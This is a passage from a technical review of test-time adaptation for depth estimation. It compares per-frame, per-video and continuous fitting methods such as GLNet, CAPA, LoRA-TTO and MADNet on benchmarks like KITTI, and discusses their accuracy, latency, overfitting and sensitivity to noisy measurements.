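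As the previous section showed, which weights were updated mattered just as much. Nearly all of the gain came from the depth encoder, and updating it alone gave an AbsRel of 0.099. Updating only the depth decoder raised AbsRel to 0.156. Updating the whole network reduced the share of pixels within a factor of 1.25 of the true depth from 87.9% to 72.9%.

All these single-camera scores are computed after per-image rescaling, so they don't measure errors in overall scale. A stereo version of the experiment avoids this problem by fitting the depth encoder to the left and right images and getting the scale from the known distance between the cameras. AbsRel fell from 0.109 to 0.076, so the benefit of fitting doesn't depend on rescaling, at least for a vehicle with two cameras.

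### Restoring the weights or carrying them forward

McCraith and colleagues also tried continuous adaptation, with five steps per frame and no resets within a video. On the 697 test frames, it reached an AbsRel of 0.105. Per-input fitting reached 0.089 with 50 steps per frame and 0.102 with five. With the same number of steps, keeping the weights between frames therefore gave no advantage on this test set, perhaps because its video sequences are short.

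For longer sequences, they used the KITTI odometry data, which consists of 11 drives of 491 to 4,981 frames. They lowered the step size from 0.1 to 0.01 for both methods but did not explain why.

| Method | AbsRel | RMSE | Within a factor of 1.25 | Within a factor of 1.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | 0.147 | 5.17 m | 80.5% | 97.8% |
| Per-input fitting, 50 steps | 0.116 | 4.29 m | 77.2% | 89.3% |
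| Continuous, 5 steps per frame | 0.113 | 4.45 m | 87.4% | 98.1% |

Continuous adaptation improved every measure. Per-input fitting improved the average errors but made both shares worse. After fitting, 10.7% of pixels were wrong by more than a factor of 1.95, compared with 2.2% for the frozen model. If those figures are right, a vehicle would get depth maps with lower average error but nearly five times as many gross errors.

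Fitting may have failed badly on some frames and improved the rest, but the paper's other figures constrain this explanation. The shares imply a root mean square error in log depth of at least 0.24 over all pixels together, while the paper reports 0.181. These values can both be correct if the software averaged the errors of individual frames and the failures were concentrated in a small part of the data.

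A difference in counting could also explain the figures. About 9% of the frames may have produced invalid depth maps, which scored zero in the share columns but were left out of the average errors. The remaining frames would then have 84.8% of pixels within a factor of 1.25 and 98.1% within a factor of 1.95, both slightly better than the frozen model. McCraith and colleagues don't discuss the discrepancy, so a mistake in the table is also possible. Either of the first two explanations would mean that fitting sometimes failed even though every frame began from good weights.

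### A depth map that arrives 35 metres late

A vehicle moving at 15 m/s travels about 35 m in the 2.354 seconds that 50 steps take. A tree that was 40 m ahead when the camera took the picture is less than 5 m ahead when the depth map is ready. KITTI's camera takes ten frames a second, so another 23 frames arrive in that time.

Faster processors would shorten the delay, but fitting would still take much longer than running the frozen model. Each step takes about as long as two ordinary predictions, and the whole fit takes about 107 times as long as one. Five steps take 0.291 seconds, or 4.4 m of travel, and give a little under half of the best improvement. A robot moving at 1.5 m/s would cover only 3.5 m during 50 steps. That may be acceptable for mapping, but it is a long way to travel blind among trees.

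The software could also skip the frames that don't need fitting. *Uncertainty-aware Test-Time Training (UT³) for Efficient On-the-fly Domain Adaptive Dense Regression* (2025) applies this idea to a network based on Monodepth2. The network estimates its own uncertainty, and the software adapts it only when that uncertainty passes a threshold. This reduces the average delay but not the delay on a frame that needs fitting. In an unfamiliar forest, where the vehicle most needs adaptation, most frames might pass the threshold, so the vehicle would save little time.

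### Staying close to the first prediction

Chen, Schmid and Sminchisescu (2019), in *Self-supervised Learning with Geometric Constraints in Monocular Video*, dealt with overfitting by adding a penalty. Their system, GLNet, has networks for depth, camera motion and optical flow (the movement of each pixel between frames). At test time, it takes 50 steps on one frame and its two neighbours, starting from the source weights, to minimise

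L + ‖Λ − Λᵖ‖ + ‖Θ − Θᵗ‖

Here L is the self-supervised loss, Λ the current outputs, Λᵖ the first predictions, Θ the current weights and Θᵗ the source weights. The two added terms grow as the outputs and weights move away from their starting values.

Fitting lowered AbsRel on KITTI from 0.135 to 0.099. Without the penalty, the error fell at first, but the network quickly overfitted to the test frame. With the penalty, the error did not rise again within the 50 steps. The penalty relies on the first prediction being roughly right. If the network is badly wrong, as it may be after a large domain shift, the penalty would limit a needed correction.

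Chen and colleagues compared two ways of minimising this loss, updating the network's weights or keeping them fixed and adjusting the depth map, camera motion and optical flow directly. Both gave similar gains in accuracy, but updating the weights took about 40 seconds per frame, while adjusting the outputs took about 2 seconds. Doing both gave the best result. Adjusting only the outputs also leaves no weights to restore afterwards.

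This conflicts with the result from McCraith and colleagues, who got almost no improvement by adjusting the outputs directly. The losses probably account for much of the difference. GLNet's loss also requires the 3D points predicted from neighbouring frames to coincide. On a plain wall, the photometric loss gives almost no gradient, but two depth maps can still place the wall in different positions, so the 3D term can adjust its predicted depth. When Chen and colleagues trained and fitted the system with only their version of the photometric loss, fitting reduced AbsRel by 0.014, compared with 0.035 when they included the 3D term. They didn't break down the results for output adjustment in this way, so this explanation is a guess.

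GLNet also provides one of the few results here that involve a change of dataset. Chen and colleagues trained it on Cityscapes, which shows European city streets filmed with a different camera, and tested it on KITTI. After fitting, its AbsRel was 0.129, slightly better than the 0.135 for the frozen version trained on KITTI. A simpler frozen baseline trained on Cityscapes scored 0.206. There is no score for the Cityscapes-trained GLNet before fitting, so it's unclear how much of the improvement over that baseline came from better training and how much from adaptation. Both datasets show paved roads, and the scores were again computed after per-image rescaling, as is usual for networks of this kind.

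### One fit for a whole video

A pair of neighbouring frames gives little information about distant objects. If a camera with a focal length of 720 pixels moves forward 1 m, a 10% error in the depth of a point 10 m ahead and 2 m to one side changes the point's predicted position in the next frame by 1.6 pixels. For a point 40 m ahead and equally far to the side, the same percentage error changes the position by only 0.09 pixels, which is easily lost in image noise. Frames taken further apart give a much clearer signal, so some researchers fit the network once to an entire video and restore the weights before the next video.

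*Consistent Video Depth Estimation* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2020) fine-tunes a depth network on each handheld video. The program COLMAP first works out the camera's position in every frame by tracking points through the video (structure from motion). An optical-flow network then matches pixels between pairs of frames, some far apart. For each matched pixel, the software uses the predicted depth to calculate where the point should appear in the other frame. The loss is the distance between that position and the match, plus a smaller term for disagreement between the two frames' disparities. Training makes 20 passes over all the pairs and produces one set of weights for the whole video.

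The gains indoors were large. On ScanNet, a dataset of scanned rooms, AbsRel fell from 0.208 to 0.073. On a set of object scans from the TUM dataset, for which Luo and colleagues supplied the true camera positions, the relative error in disparity fell from 0.306 to 0.144. The depth maps also became steadier. In Luo and colleagues' own videos of static scenes, a measure of how far fixed points drift over time fell from 13.2% to 2.1%. Fitting frames separately does not ensure this steadiness, because nothing ties one frame's depth map to the next.

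On KITTI, AbsRel rose from 0.128 to 0.130 even though more than 80% of the frames improved, so the error in the frames that got worse must have risen, on average, by more than four times as much as it fell in the others. The average squared relative error, which is more sensitive to large mistakes, doubled from 1.04 to 2.09. Luo and colleagues traced the failures to large moving objects, which caused COLMAP to estimate the wrong camera positions. Restoring the weights after each video keeps such an error out of the next video, but the error can still affect every frame that shares the faulty fit.

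The method can't run on a moving vehicle because it needs the whole video before it starts. It is also too slow, taking 40 minutes to fit 244 frames on four graphics processors.

Izquierdo and Civera (2022), in *SfM-TTR*, simplified the procedure by fitting the network directly to COLMAP's 3D points. These points have no metric scale, so the software first multiplies their depths by the factor that best matches the network's predictions. It then updates the encoder for 200 steps to reduce the remaining difference between the two sets of depths, giving less weight to points that COLMAP placed poorly. This takes about 2 seconds per frame. Because the points are scaled to match the network's predictions, the fit can correct the shape of a scene but not a scale error that affects the whole sequence.

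They also applied the photometric method of McCraith and colleagues to newer networks, fitting each frame separately, which makes the paper a partial replication. The table gives AbsRel on KITTI, measured against more accurate true depths than the earlier experiments used. AdaBins has no pose network, so the photometric method doesn't work with it.

| Network | Frozen | Photometric, each frame | 3D points, whole sequence |
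|---|---|---|---|
| ManyDepth | 0.064 | 0.056 | 0.057 |
| DIFFNet | 0.071 | 0.057 | 0.056 |
| CADepth | 0.078 | 0.088 | 0.068 |
| AdaBins | 0.072 | not possible | 0.060 |

Photometric fitting improved two networks by 13% and 20% but made CADepth 13% worse. Izquierdo and Civera think CADepth needed its own settings. Their method improved all four networks with the same settings. Unlike the other three, AdaBins learned metric scale from true depths and was scored without rescaling, so its gain is in metric accuracy.

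The two methods helped at different distances. For DIFFNet, photometric fitting reduced the error on nearby objects but had no effect or was slightly harmful further away. Fitting to 3D points helped most at medium and long range, and was equal to the photometric method or slightly worse within 10 m. A slow robot that mainly needs accurate depth for the next few metres might therefore do better with the photometric loss, and a fast vehicle with the 3D points.

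However, the method doesn't always give the lowest error. On Monodepth2, using the older ground-truth depths, it lowered AbsRel from 0.115 to 0.098. McCraith and colleagues reached 0.089 from the same starting point by fitting the network to each frame.

In these tests, updating the whole network gave almost the same accuracy as updating only the encoder. DIFFNet's AbsRel was 0.057 with the whole network updated and 0.056 with only the encoder updated, and the differences were similarly small for the other three networks. The severe damage that McCraith and colleagues saw from updating decoders may therefore depend as much on their loss, optimiser or large step size as on the decoders.

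In a few KITTI scenes, the camera moved too little for COLMAP to work, so Izquierdo and Civera used the frozen model's predictions instead. This fallback helps only when COLMAP visibly fails. A reconstruction that looks complete but has the wrong camera positions, like those that hurt Luo and colleagues' results, would still be used to fit the network.

### Harm that starts from good weights

The most systematic study of per-input fitting concerns segmentation, or labelling every pixel with the kind of object it shows. Janouskova, Shor and colleagues (2023) compared six methods in *Single Image Test-Time Adaptation for Segmentation*. They restarted from the source weights for every image, partly to separate the quality of a method from the choice of when to reset.

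They tuned the methods on 40 images from a driving game, each in its original form and with nine kinds of synthetic damage, such as fog, blur and noise, at three levels of severity. The score is the overlap between predicted and true regions divided by their combined area, averaged over each image and expressed as a percentage. The best method raised it from 35.2 to 38.7 by using a second network, trained in advance to repair faulty segmentations, and treating the repaired version as the label. On a similar set of everyday photographs, the best method used the network's own predictions as labels and raised the score from 55.0 to 58.3.

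On the driving images, every method but one helped at the mildest level of damage, but at the most severe level many made the segmentation worse or improved it only slightly. The averages don't show this difference. Every fit started from the source weights, so accumulated errors can't explain it. The substitute loss was misleading on badly damaged images, and resetting the weights can't correct that.

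No single setting worked well everywhere. Janouskova and colleagues found that choosing settings separately for each kind and severity of damage would substantially improve results for many kinds. Doing so requires knowing what the domain shift is, and that information may not be available to a vehicle in a new place. The network's uncertainty was a good indicator of how poor its segmentation was before adaptation. Software could use it to decide which method to apply, though the researchers left that for future work.

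The choice of score also changed some conclusions. On real street images from Cityscapes, the repair method raised the per-image score from 34.4 to 34.7 but lowered the standard score, which pools all the images before computing the overlap, from 42.9 to 40.4. The odometry results above show a similar split, so a single average is weak evidence that fitting is safe.

Unlike depth estimation, segmentation has no photometric loss, and its errors are not measured in metres. The findings on severe damage and on settings are still relevant because they concern the general problem of minimizing a substitute loss on one image.

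### Fitting foundation models

Foundation models start with much lower error in unfamiliar places, which leaves less for adaptation to correct. Recent experiments still report gains, but they use different losses, so they don't directly replicate the 2020 test.

*Re-Depth Anything* (Bhattarai and Rhodin, 2025) adapts Depth Anything V2, a foundation model for relative depth, to one image at a time. A single image provides no second frame to reconstruct, so the method adds artificial light from random directions, shading the image according to the predicted depth. A diffusion model, a type of image generator, then scores how realistic the result looks. If the predicted depth has a dent where there should be a bump, the shading looks odd, and the method uses the gradient of the score to adjust the depth and remove the odd shading. This lowered relative error by up to 11.4% on three benchmarks.

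Overfitting also appeared when Bhattarai and Rhodin updated the whole network: patterns on flat surfaces turned into false relief in the depth map. They therefore froze the encoder and updated the decoder, along with the features the encoder had produced for that image. Nearly the opposite choice worked for McCraith and colleagues, so updating the encoder and freezing the decoder isn't a general rule. The results also varied noticeably with the random seed, and the final depth map is an average over several runs, which multiplies the computation. Shading doesn't depend on absolute distance, so the method can't correct metric scale.

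Other work adapts models that reconstruct a scene from several images. *Test3R* (2025) starts from DUSt3R, which predicts 3D points from a pair of images and may give different points for the same image when it is paired with a different one. Test3R adapts the model to each scene by making those predictions agree. This removes contradictions between the predictions but may not correct an error they all share.

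*Self-Geometry* (Youn, Kye and colleagues, 2026) uses a separate program to match points between images, which provides outside evidence for the adaptation. It adapts three families of foundation models, VGGT, π³ and Depth Anything 3, by training a small set of added weights while the original weights stay frozen, so discarding the added weights restores the model.

Their method also addresses the problem, described in the previous section, that a wrong camera motion can hide a wrong depth. If the camera's motion is known, a point seen in one image must lie on a particular line in the other image, whatever its depth. The distance from that line therefore tests the motion alone. A second loss tests depth and motion together by predicting exactly where the point should appear. When the gradients of the two losses conflict, the software replaces the second loss's gradient g with

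g − (g · h / |h|²)h

where h is the gradient of the line loss. This removes the part of g that would undo the correction to the motion.

Youn and colleagues report better camera positions and 3D geometry on average across six models and four datasets. Fitting a scene of up to 100 frames takes a few minutes on a recent workstation graphics processor, so the method suits mapping better than driving. Before fitting, the software discards the matches that disagree most with the original model, in two rounds that each remove about 10%. This removes many false matches when the model is roughly right, but it could discard correct matches that would have shown the error when the model is badly wrong.

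## Benchmark tests that fit each image to a few measured depths

Sparse depth is in metres, so fitting to it can correct the overall scale of a scene as well as its shape. But only 0.03% to 4.5% of the pixels in an image are measured in the benchmarks below. As the earlier five-pixel example showed, a depth map can match every measurement and still miss a tree trunk between two of them. Overfitting to an input here means matching the measured pixels while the depth gets worse between or beyond them.

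Methods differ in how much they adjust to fit the measured depths. Some change only two numbers, some change the network's input or internal state, and some train a small set of added weights.

### Two numbers per image

*A Simple yet Effective Test-Time Adaptation for Zero-Shot Monocular Metric Depth Estimation* (Marsal, Chapoutot and colleagues, 2024) adjusts only the scale and shift of the relative disparity d predicted by Depth Anything, a foundation model. It uses RANSAC to find the scale α and shift β that fit 1/Z = αd + β to the measured depths Z. RANSAC fits many small random samples of the points and keeps the fit that matches the most points, so a few bad points have little influence. The fit adds about 7 ms to a prediction that takes 113 ms.

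With 16 simulated lidar beams, AbsRel on KITTI was 0.060, worse than the 0.046 of a version of Depth Anything fine-tuned on KITTI's true depths. On NYU's indoor scenes, AbsRel was 0.039, better than the 0.056 of a version fine-tuned on NYU.

Fitting only two numbers, α and β, to each image can still overfit. In another test on KITTI, fitting them to a single lidar beam per image gave an AbsRel of 0.152, while using one average α and β for the whole dataset gave 0.106. The points from a single beam may cover too narrow a range of distances to determine both numbers.

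A scale-and-shift fit can also reduce the error at some pixels while increasing it at others. *Selecting the Minimizer* (Kim, Kim and Choi, 2026) applied one to UniDepthV2, a foundation model that already predicts depth in metres. On DDAD, a driving dataset, RMSE fell from 14.8 m to 13.9 m, but the mean absolute error (MAE) rose from 5.2 m to 5.8 m. Least squares gives the most weight to the largest errors, so it can reduce those while increasing many smaller ones. The fit also can't move one misplaced tree without moving everything else at the same predicted depth.

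### Adjusting the input or the internal state

Marigold-DC uses a diffusion model that produces a depth map by removing noise in 50 steps. During these steps, Marigold-DC adjusts the model's latent (its compressed internal version of the depth map), along with a global scale and shift, to reduce the error at the measured points. TestPromptDC instead adds trainable values to the image's pixels before the image enters the network. Neither method changes the trained weights.

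Marigold-DC and TestPromptDC can adjust predicted depths in far more ways than a scale-and-shift fit, and can correct the shape of a scene. They are also slow. Kim and colleagues measured 22 seconds per image for Marigold-DC and 6.8 seconds for TestPromptDC on a recent graphics processor.

### CAPA's small adapters

*Depth Completion as Parameter-Efficient Test-Time Adaptation* (Ke, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents CAPA, a method that freezes a foundation model and trains a small addition to its image encoder. One version uses low-rank adapters (LoRA), which replace a weight matrix W with W + BA, where B and A are long, thin matrices. For a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix, a rank-4 adapter has 8,000 trainable numbers instead of a million. The other version adds 16 trainable vectors, called prompt tokens, to the image features entering each attention layer. Each version trains about 390,000 numbers,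 or 0.04% of the model.

The software takes 100 steps. In each step, it predicts depth, finds the scale and shift that best fit the measured points, and updates the added parameters to reduce the remaining absolute error. For video, all frames in a sequence share one set of added parameters, and each step uses a random tenth of the frames. CAPA's main video results come from this shared version, which can't start until the whole sequence is available.

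Ke and colleagues tested directly for overfitting to the measurements by computing AbsRel separately at the measured pixels and everywhere else. They used two indoor datasets. The ScanNet test used 100 random points per image, with noise added to 10% of them, and the 7-Scenes test used points obtained through structure from motion. OMNI-DC, included for comparison, is a network trained in advance to take sparse depth as input.

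| Method | ScanNet, measured pixels | ScanNet, elsewhere | 7-Scenes, measured pixels | 7-Scenes, elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OMNI-DC | 0.4% | 1.5% | 1.7% | 3.3% |
| Marigold-DC | 2.4% | 3.7% | 1.8% | 4.1% |
| TestPromptDC | 3.1% | 3.8% | 1.7% | 3.1% |
| CAPA, adapters | 0.8% | 0.9% | 1.6% | 2.8% |
| CAPA, prompt tokens | 0.9% | 1.0% | 1.7% | 2.6% |

On ScanNet, CAPA was almost as accurate away from the measured points as at them. OMNI-DC was more accurate at the points but nearly four times worse elsewhere. On 7-Scenes, CAPA was also clearly less accurate away from the points. Some of that difference may come from where the points are, since structure from motion finds points mainly on textured surfaces, where depth is often easier to estimate.

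CAPA works with so few points largely because it shares one adapter across frames. A hundred frames with 100 points each give 10,000 measurements from different positions. On a subset of ScanNet with 50 noisy points per image, fitting a separate adapter to each frame gave an AbsRel of 2.4%, worse than the 2.1% of the frozen model after a scale-and-shift fit, because each adapter overfitted to its 50 points. Sharing one adapter across the sequence reduced the error to 1.0%. With separate adapters, the error fell to 1.7% with 100 points per image and 0.9% with 500. With more than 500 points, separate adapters were slightly more accurate than a shared one.

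Updating the encoder worked better than updating the decoder, as it had for McCraith and colleagues. On city streets with eight lidar beams, training only CAPA's depth decoder gave an AbsRel of 9.1%, while training the adapters in the encoder gave 7.7%, even though the decoder has about 80 times as many trainable parameters as the adapters. Training the whole model gave 7.4%.

CAPA takes 149 seconds to process a 100-frame video, compared with 9 seconds for the frozen model, 1,615 for Marigold-DC and 2,671 for TestPromptDC. Ke and colleagues recommend CAPA for offline work such as 3D mapping.

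### Choosing among equally good fits

Kim and colleagues asked which of the many depth maps that match the measurements a method ends up with. They studied LoRA-TTO, which adds rank-8 adapters to UniDepthV2's decoder and takes 40 steps per image. They show that, once the software has found the best scale and shift, the loss is exactly

L = Var(y)(1 − ρ²)

Here y is the measured depths, and ρ is their correlation with the network's predictions at the same pixels. In the earlier example, the true distances of 4, 6 and 11 m have a variance of 8.67, and ρ² is 0.942, so the loss is 0.5. This equals the mean square of the three errors left after the fit.

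This formula helps explain why step size is hard to choose. Every gradient is multiplied by the variance of the depths, which is much larger on a highway than in a room. Across 50 test images, the starting loss ranged from 0.001 to 640. LoRA-TTO's optimiser compensates for much of this difference, but tripling the standard learning rate still made the final error nearly four times that of the frozen model.

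The usual initialization also wastes steps. An adapter's change to the weights is proportional to the product AB, and A starts at zero so that the network is initially unchanged. While A is zero, changing B has no effect, and B's random starting values determine the direction of the first steps. On DDAD, the MAE of runs that differed only in these values had a standard deviation of 0.11 m.

The larger problem is still that many fits are possible. Even the densest lidar frame, with 18,966 measurements, leaves at least 95% of the adapter's 438,784 directions of change unconstrained. In the experiments, LoRA-TTO kept changing unmeasured pixels after the loss had almost stopped falling. Those changes generally improved the depth map, but the loss doesn't guarantee that.

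Kim and colleagues therefore choose the fit with an explicit rule that corrects the depth map itself, called semiparametric residual propagation:

1. The software fits scale and shift, then computes the remaining error at each measured pixel.
2. It fits those errors with the curve c₀ + c₁z² + c₂ log z, where z is the predicted depth, and applies this correction to every pixel.
3. It spreads whatever error remains from the measured pixels to the others. The correction δ must match the error exactly at each measured pixel. Elsewhere, it minimises the sum of w(δᵢ − δⱼ)² over all pairs of neighbouring pixels i and j.

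The weight w is high where both the image and the predicted depth are smooth, and low where either has a sharp edge. Suppose depth is measured at both ends of a row of five pixels, and the predictions there need corrections of 1 m and 2 m. On a smooth surface, the corrections along the row are 1, 1.25, 1.5, 1.75 and 2 m. With a sharp edge after the third pixel, they are close to 1, 1, 1, 2 and 2 m.

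Because this method spreads corrections instead of depths, it keeps a trunk that the network found between two measured points, but it generally can't add one that the network missed. The correction in step 3 always lies between the smallest and largest corrections at the measured pixels, so if both neighbours need no correction, the gap between them gets none either. The curve in step 2 adjusts pixels far from any measurement, but it makes the same adjustment to all pixels with the same predicted depth.

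When Kim and colleagues also adapt the weights, they replace the zero start with a calculated first step. This step uses the eight strongest components of each layer's gradient, and they compute its length with a formula. They then run ordinary adaptation and correct the result with residual propagation.

The table compares the methods on two driving datasets. TestPromptDC's scores come from Kim and colleagues' own reimplementation, so the original might do better.

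| Method | KITTI MAE | KITTI RMSE | DDAD MAE | DDAD RMSE | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scale and shift only | 1.42 m | 3.02 m | 5.89 m | 14.09 m | 0.09 s |
| TestPromptDC | 1.12 m | 2.37 m | 5.97 m | 13.21 m | 6.8 s |
| Marigold-DC, one sample | 0.58 m | 1.68 m | 2.97 m | 7.87 m | 22 s |
| LoRA-TTO, 40 steps | 0.44 m | 1.37 m | 2.00 m | 5.94 m | 4.3 s |
| Residual propagation, no weight changes | 0.34 m | 1.45 m | 1.48 m | 6.33 m | 0.11 s |
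| Calculated start, 10 steps, propagation | 0.32 m | 1.30 m | 1.39 m | 5.49 m | 1.7 s |
| Calculated start, 40 steps, propagation | 0.31 m | 1.33 m | 1.34 m | 5.70 m | 4.5 s |

On KITTI and DDAD, the new method's MAE after 10 steps was 27% and 31% lower than LoRA-TTO's after 40. Its RMSE was only 5% and 7% lower, so the largest errors improved much less. On the other three datasets, the two methods differed by less than 2% on both measures. In a separate test, 10 steps from the calculated start gave worse results than the frozen model on 1.5% of images, compared with 0.5% for 10 steps from the usual start and none for 40 steps from either start.

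The KITTI result is weak evidence about large gaps between measurements, because 96% of the pixels scored in that test lie within four pixels of a lidar point. DDAD is more informative. On that dataset, residual propagation alone had 14% less squared error than LoRA-TTO within four pixels of a measurement, 19% more between 4 and 16 pixels away, and 2.3 times as much between 16 and 64 pixels away.

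Standard protections against overfitting did not help LoRA-TTO. Kim and colleagues withheld some measured points and stopped adapting when the error at those points stopped improving, but this raised the final MAE by 8.6%. The measured points are not a representative sample of the image, so low error at the withheld points doesn't ensure accuracy elsewhere. A penalty for moving away from the starting weights raised MAE by 21%. A similar penalty in GLNet had helped with the photometric loss, but GLNet's penalty also restrained the outputs at every pixel.

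### Whether the weights need to change

With plenty of lidar points, most of the gain doesn't require changing the network's weights. On both driving datasets, residual propagation alone reduced MAE from that of a scale-and-shift fit by about 97% as much as the best 40-step method did. It took 0.11 seconds, during which a vehicle at 15 m/s travels 1.6 m. The same vehicle would travel 65 m during LoRA-TTO's 40 steps.

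The claim that it beats weight adaptation holds only for some measures. Its MAE was lower than LoRA-TTO's on three of the five datasets, but its RMSE was higher on all five. On VOID, whose measurements come from tracked image points, its MAE was 12% higher. It was also 12% higher on NYU's images of rooms when each image had only ten measurements. Adapting the weights seems to help most where the measurements leave large gaps, probably because the network can fill them using what it has learned about scenes.

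Neither approach works well when the measurements don't cover the distant part of an outdoor scene. Kim and colleagues removed the farthest quarter of the lidar points from 100 KITTI images. LoRA-TTO's MAE rose from 0.44 m to 2.52 m. Residual propagation alone reached 3.06 m, and the 10-step combination 2.05 m. On the full KITTI test set, UniDepthV2 without any measurements had an MAE of 1.54 m, so fitting it to nearby points appears to have made it worse. Changes to the weights can't be the main cause, because residual propagation, which doesn't change them, had the largest error. All three methods begin by fitting scale and shift to the nearby points, and a small error in that fit can grow with distance.

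CAPA did much better on a similar test indoors. When Ke and colleagues kept only points within 5 m on iBims, a set of indoor images, CAPA's AbsRel was 2.0%, compared with 3.9% for the frozen model. OMNI-DC's error was 10.8%, compared with 1.5% when it had 100 points spread across the image. Rooms extend less far beyond the measured range than roads do, which may explain much of the difference from the KITTI results.

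Learning the update rule in advance can also make adaptation faster. In *Rapid Network Adaptation* (2023), Yeo, Kar and colleagues train a small controller network that receives an error signal, such as the mismatch with sparse depth. In a single pass, it outputs settings that adjust the main network's internal features, which is orders of magnitude faster than repeated gradient steps. But the controller learns from training data too, so its corrections could be less reliable in an unfamiliar environment.

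### Known camera geometry instead of measured depth

A calibrated camera provides exact information even without a depth sensor, because its focal length and image centre determine the ray through each pixel. *IntriAdapt* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2026) uses these rays to adapt MoGe2, a foundation model that predicts a 3D point for every pixel.

The software first shifts all the points along the camera's axis to best fit the known focal length. It then computes the angle θ between each point's direction and the known ray, and averages 1 − cos θ over the image to get the loss. It updates adapters in the encoder for 10 steps to lower this loss, predicts depth, and resets the adapters before the next image.

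Moving a point from 10 m to 20 m along its ray doesn't change the angle the loss measures, so depth improves only if the network has learned to link direction and distance. Across ten datasets, adaptation made absolute distances more accurate, lowering AbsRel without any rescaling from 13.1% for MoGe2 with the true focal length to 12.1%. Relative depths became slightly less accurate, with the error after ideal rescaling and shifting of each depth map rising from 5.6% to 5.9%.

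Jiaxing Chen and colleagues also tried moving the predicted points directly, leaving the network unchanged. On seven sets of image sequences, this raised the depth error from 13.7% to 14.0% at a low learning rate and to 57.8% at a high one. Adapting the network's weights instead lowered the error from 13.7% to 12.6%. Residual propagation can work on the depth map alone because measured depths give the size of each correction. Viewing directions don't provide that, so the network has to turn them into depth corrections.

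Some of the correction seems to depend on the camera more than on the scene. When an adapter trained on one sequence was applied to others from the same camera, it still reduced the average error across six datasets from 13.9% to 12.5%. In a timing test on KITTI, training the adapter took 117 seconds, and each frame then took no longer to process than with the frozen model.

### Noisy and misaligned points

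Measured depths contain errors, and a method that fits them closely can copy those errors into the depth map. Scale-and-shift fitting is the least sensitive because it uses hundreds of points to determine only two numbers, so random errors mostly average out. If 500 depths have independent random errors of 1 m each, their average is typically off by about 4.5 cm.

Marsal and colleagues compared their scale-and-shift fit with two trained depth completion networks on indoor images from the NYU dataset. They added random depth errors with standard deviations from 5 cm to 1 m, and separately shifted the sparse depth sideways or vertically to imitate poor calibration between camera and lidar. Both kinds of error made the completion networks much less accurate but had little effect on the scale-and-shift fit. The networks had not been trained on such errors, and Marsal and colleagues note that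 this training could make them more robust.

Large outliers harm the fit more than small random errors do. When Marsal and colleagues used points from structure from motion on KITTI, ordinary least squares gave an AbsRel of 0.926, with almost no pixels within a factor of 1.25 of the true depth. RANSAC reduced AbsRel to 0.103. But with a single lidar beam, RANSAC gave mixed results, lowering RMSE while raising AbsRel from 0.113 to 0.131.

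The next table shows how measurement errors affected the more flexible methods in Ke and colleagues' tests. The ScanNet columns use 100 points per image, first with all of them exact and then with 10% corrupted. The 7-Scenes columns use points found by structure from motion, first with their true depths and then with the depths it estimated. All figures are AbsRel.

| Method | ScanNet, exact | ScanNet, 10% corrupted | 7-Scenes, true depths | 7-Scenes, estimated depths |
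|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen model, scale and shift | 1.9% | 2.0% | 4.4% | 4.7% |
| OMNI-DC | 1.4% | 1.5% | 2.4% | 3.3% |
| Marigold-DC | 1.8% | 3.7% | 3.4% | 4.1% |
| TestPromptDC | 1.1% | 3.8% | 2.0% | 3.1% |
| CAPA, adapters | 0.9% | 0.9% | 1.3% | 2.8% |
| CAPA, prompt tokens | 0.9% | 1.0% | 1.4% | 2.6% |

With exact points, TestPromptDC was more accurate than the frozen model, but it was much less accurate once a tenth of the points were wrong. CAPA's accuracy barely changed, because its shared adapter averages random errors over many frames. With errors from structure from motion, CAPA's error roughly doubled. The same misplaced point can appear in many frames, so averaging doesn't remove the error. Ke and colleagues had used the true depths to discard points that were off by more than 10% or 10 cm. A vehicle can't do that, so its errors could be larger.

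A loss that gives large errors less influence is a common remedy for outliers, but it can also make predictions worse. When Kim and colleagues replaced LoRA-TTO's squared error with absolute error, its final MAE was 2.5 times that of the frozen model on KITTI and 3.4 times on DDAD. CAPA uses absolute error successfully, but its learning rate is at most a tenth as high, and it also uses absolute error to fit scale and shift. LoRA-TTO's failure may therefore have come from the combination of settings.

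Misalignment matters most for narrow objects. With a focal length of 720 pixels, a trunk 30 cm wide and 20 m away is about 11 pixels across. A calibration error of one degree moves lidar points by about 12.6 pixels, enough to put the trunk's measured depth on the background beside it. Residual propagation would reproduce that misplaced depth exactly and spread the correction to neighbouring pixels. Exact matching helped on the benchmarks. With the weights frozen, replacing it with a tuned penalty raised MAE by 18%. But in their robustness tests, Kim and colleagues only removed or relocated measurements and did not corrupt the depth values, so the effect on accuracy of exactly matching wrong depths is unknown.

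## Benchmark tests that carry updated weights from frame to frame

Continuous adaptation avoids repeating the fitting for each input, and some systems that use it process frames faster than the camera captures them. But mistaken updates stay in the weights, as do corrections that suited only the previous location.

### One update per stereo pair

*Real-time self-adaptive deep stereo* (Tonioni, Tosi and colleagues, 2018) introduced MADNet, the small stereo network that Li and colleagues later tested. MADNet was designed to adapt while it runs. For each stereo pair, the software predicts a disparity map, computes the photometric loss and updates the weights once. Tonioni and colleagues scored each prediction before updating the weights, so a frame's score reflects only what the network had learned from earlier frames.

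Updating the whole network cuts its speed from 39 to 14 frames per second on a desktop graphics processor. MADNet's design allows a faster update. The network first estimates disparity at 1/64 of the image's resolution, then refines the estimate at four finer levels. Each level produces its own disparity map, so it is possible to compute a loss for one level and update only that level's layers. With this method, called MAD (modular adaptation), the network runs at 25 frames per second.

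MAD keeps a score for each level and uses it to choose the next one to update:

1. The software extends the last two losses in a straight line to get an expected loss, 2L(t−1) − L(t−2).
2. It subtracts the actual loss, L(t), to see whether the last update did better than expected.
3. It multiplies all the scores by 0.99, then adds 0.01 times the difference to the score of the level it updated last.
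4. It picks the next level at random, with higher scores making a level more likely.

If the last two losses were 0.30 and 0.28, the expected loss is 0.26. An actual loss of 0.25 then counts in the level's favour, while 0.27 counts against it.

For the main test, Tonioni and colleagues joined KITTI's videos into one stream of about 43,000 frames, or 72 minutes at ten frames per second. The stream ran from a campus to city streets, residential streets and open roads, and they never reset the weights. They also tested DispNetC, an older network with ten times as many weights.

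| Network | Version | D1-all | End-point error | Frames per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MADNet | Frozen, synthetic training only | 38.84% | 11.65 pixels | 39 |
| MADNet | Full update on every frame | 2.17% | 0.91 pixels | 14 |
| MADNet | One level per frame (MAD) | 3.37% | 1.11 pixels | 25 |
| MADNet | Frozen, tuned offline with true depths | 2.67% | 0.89 pixels | 39 |
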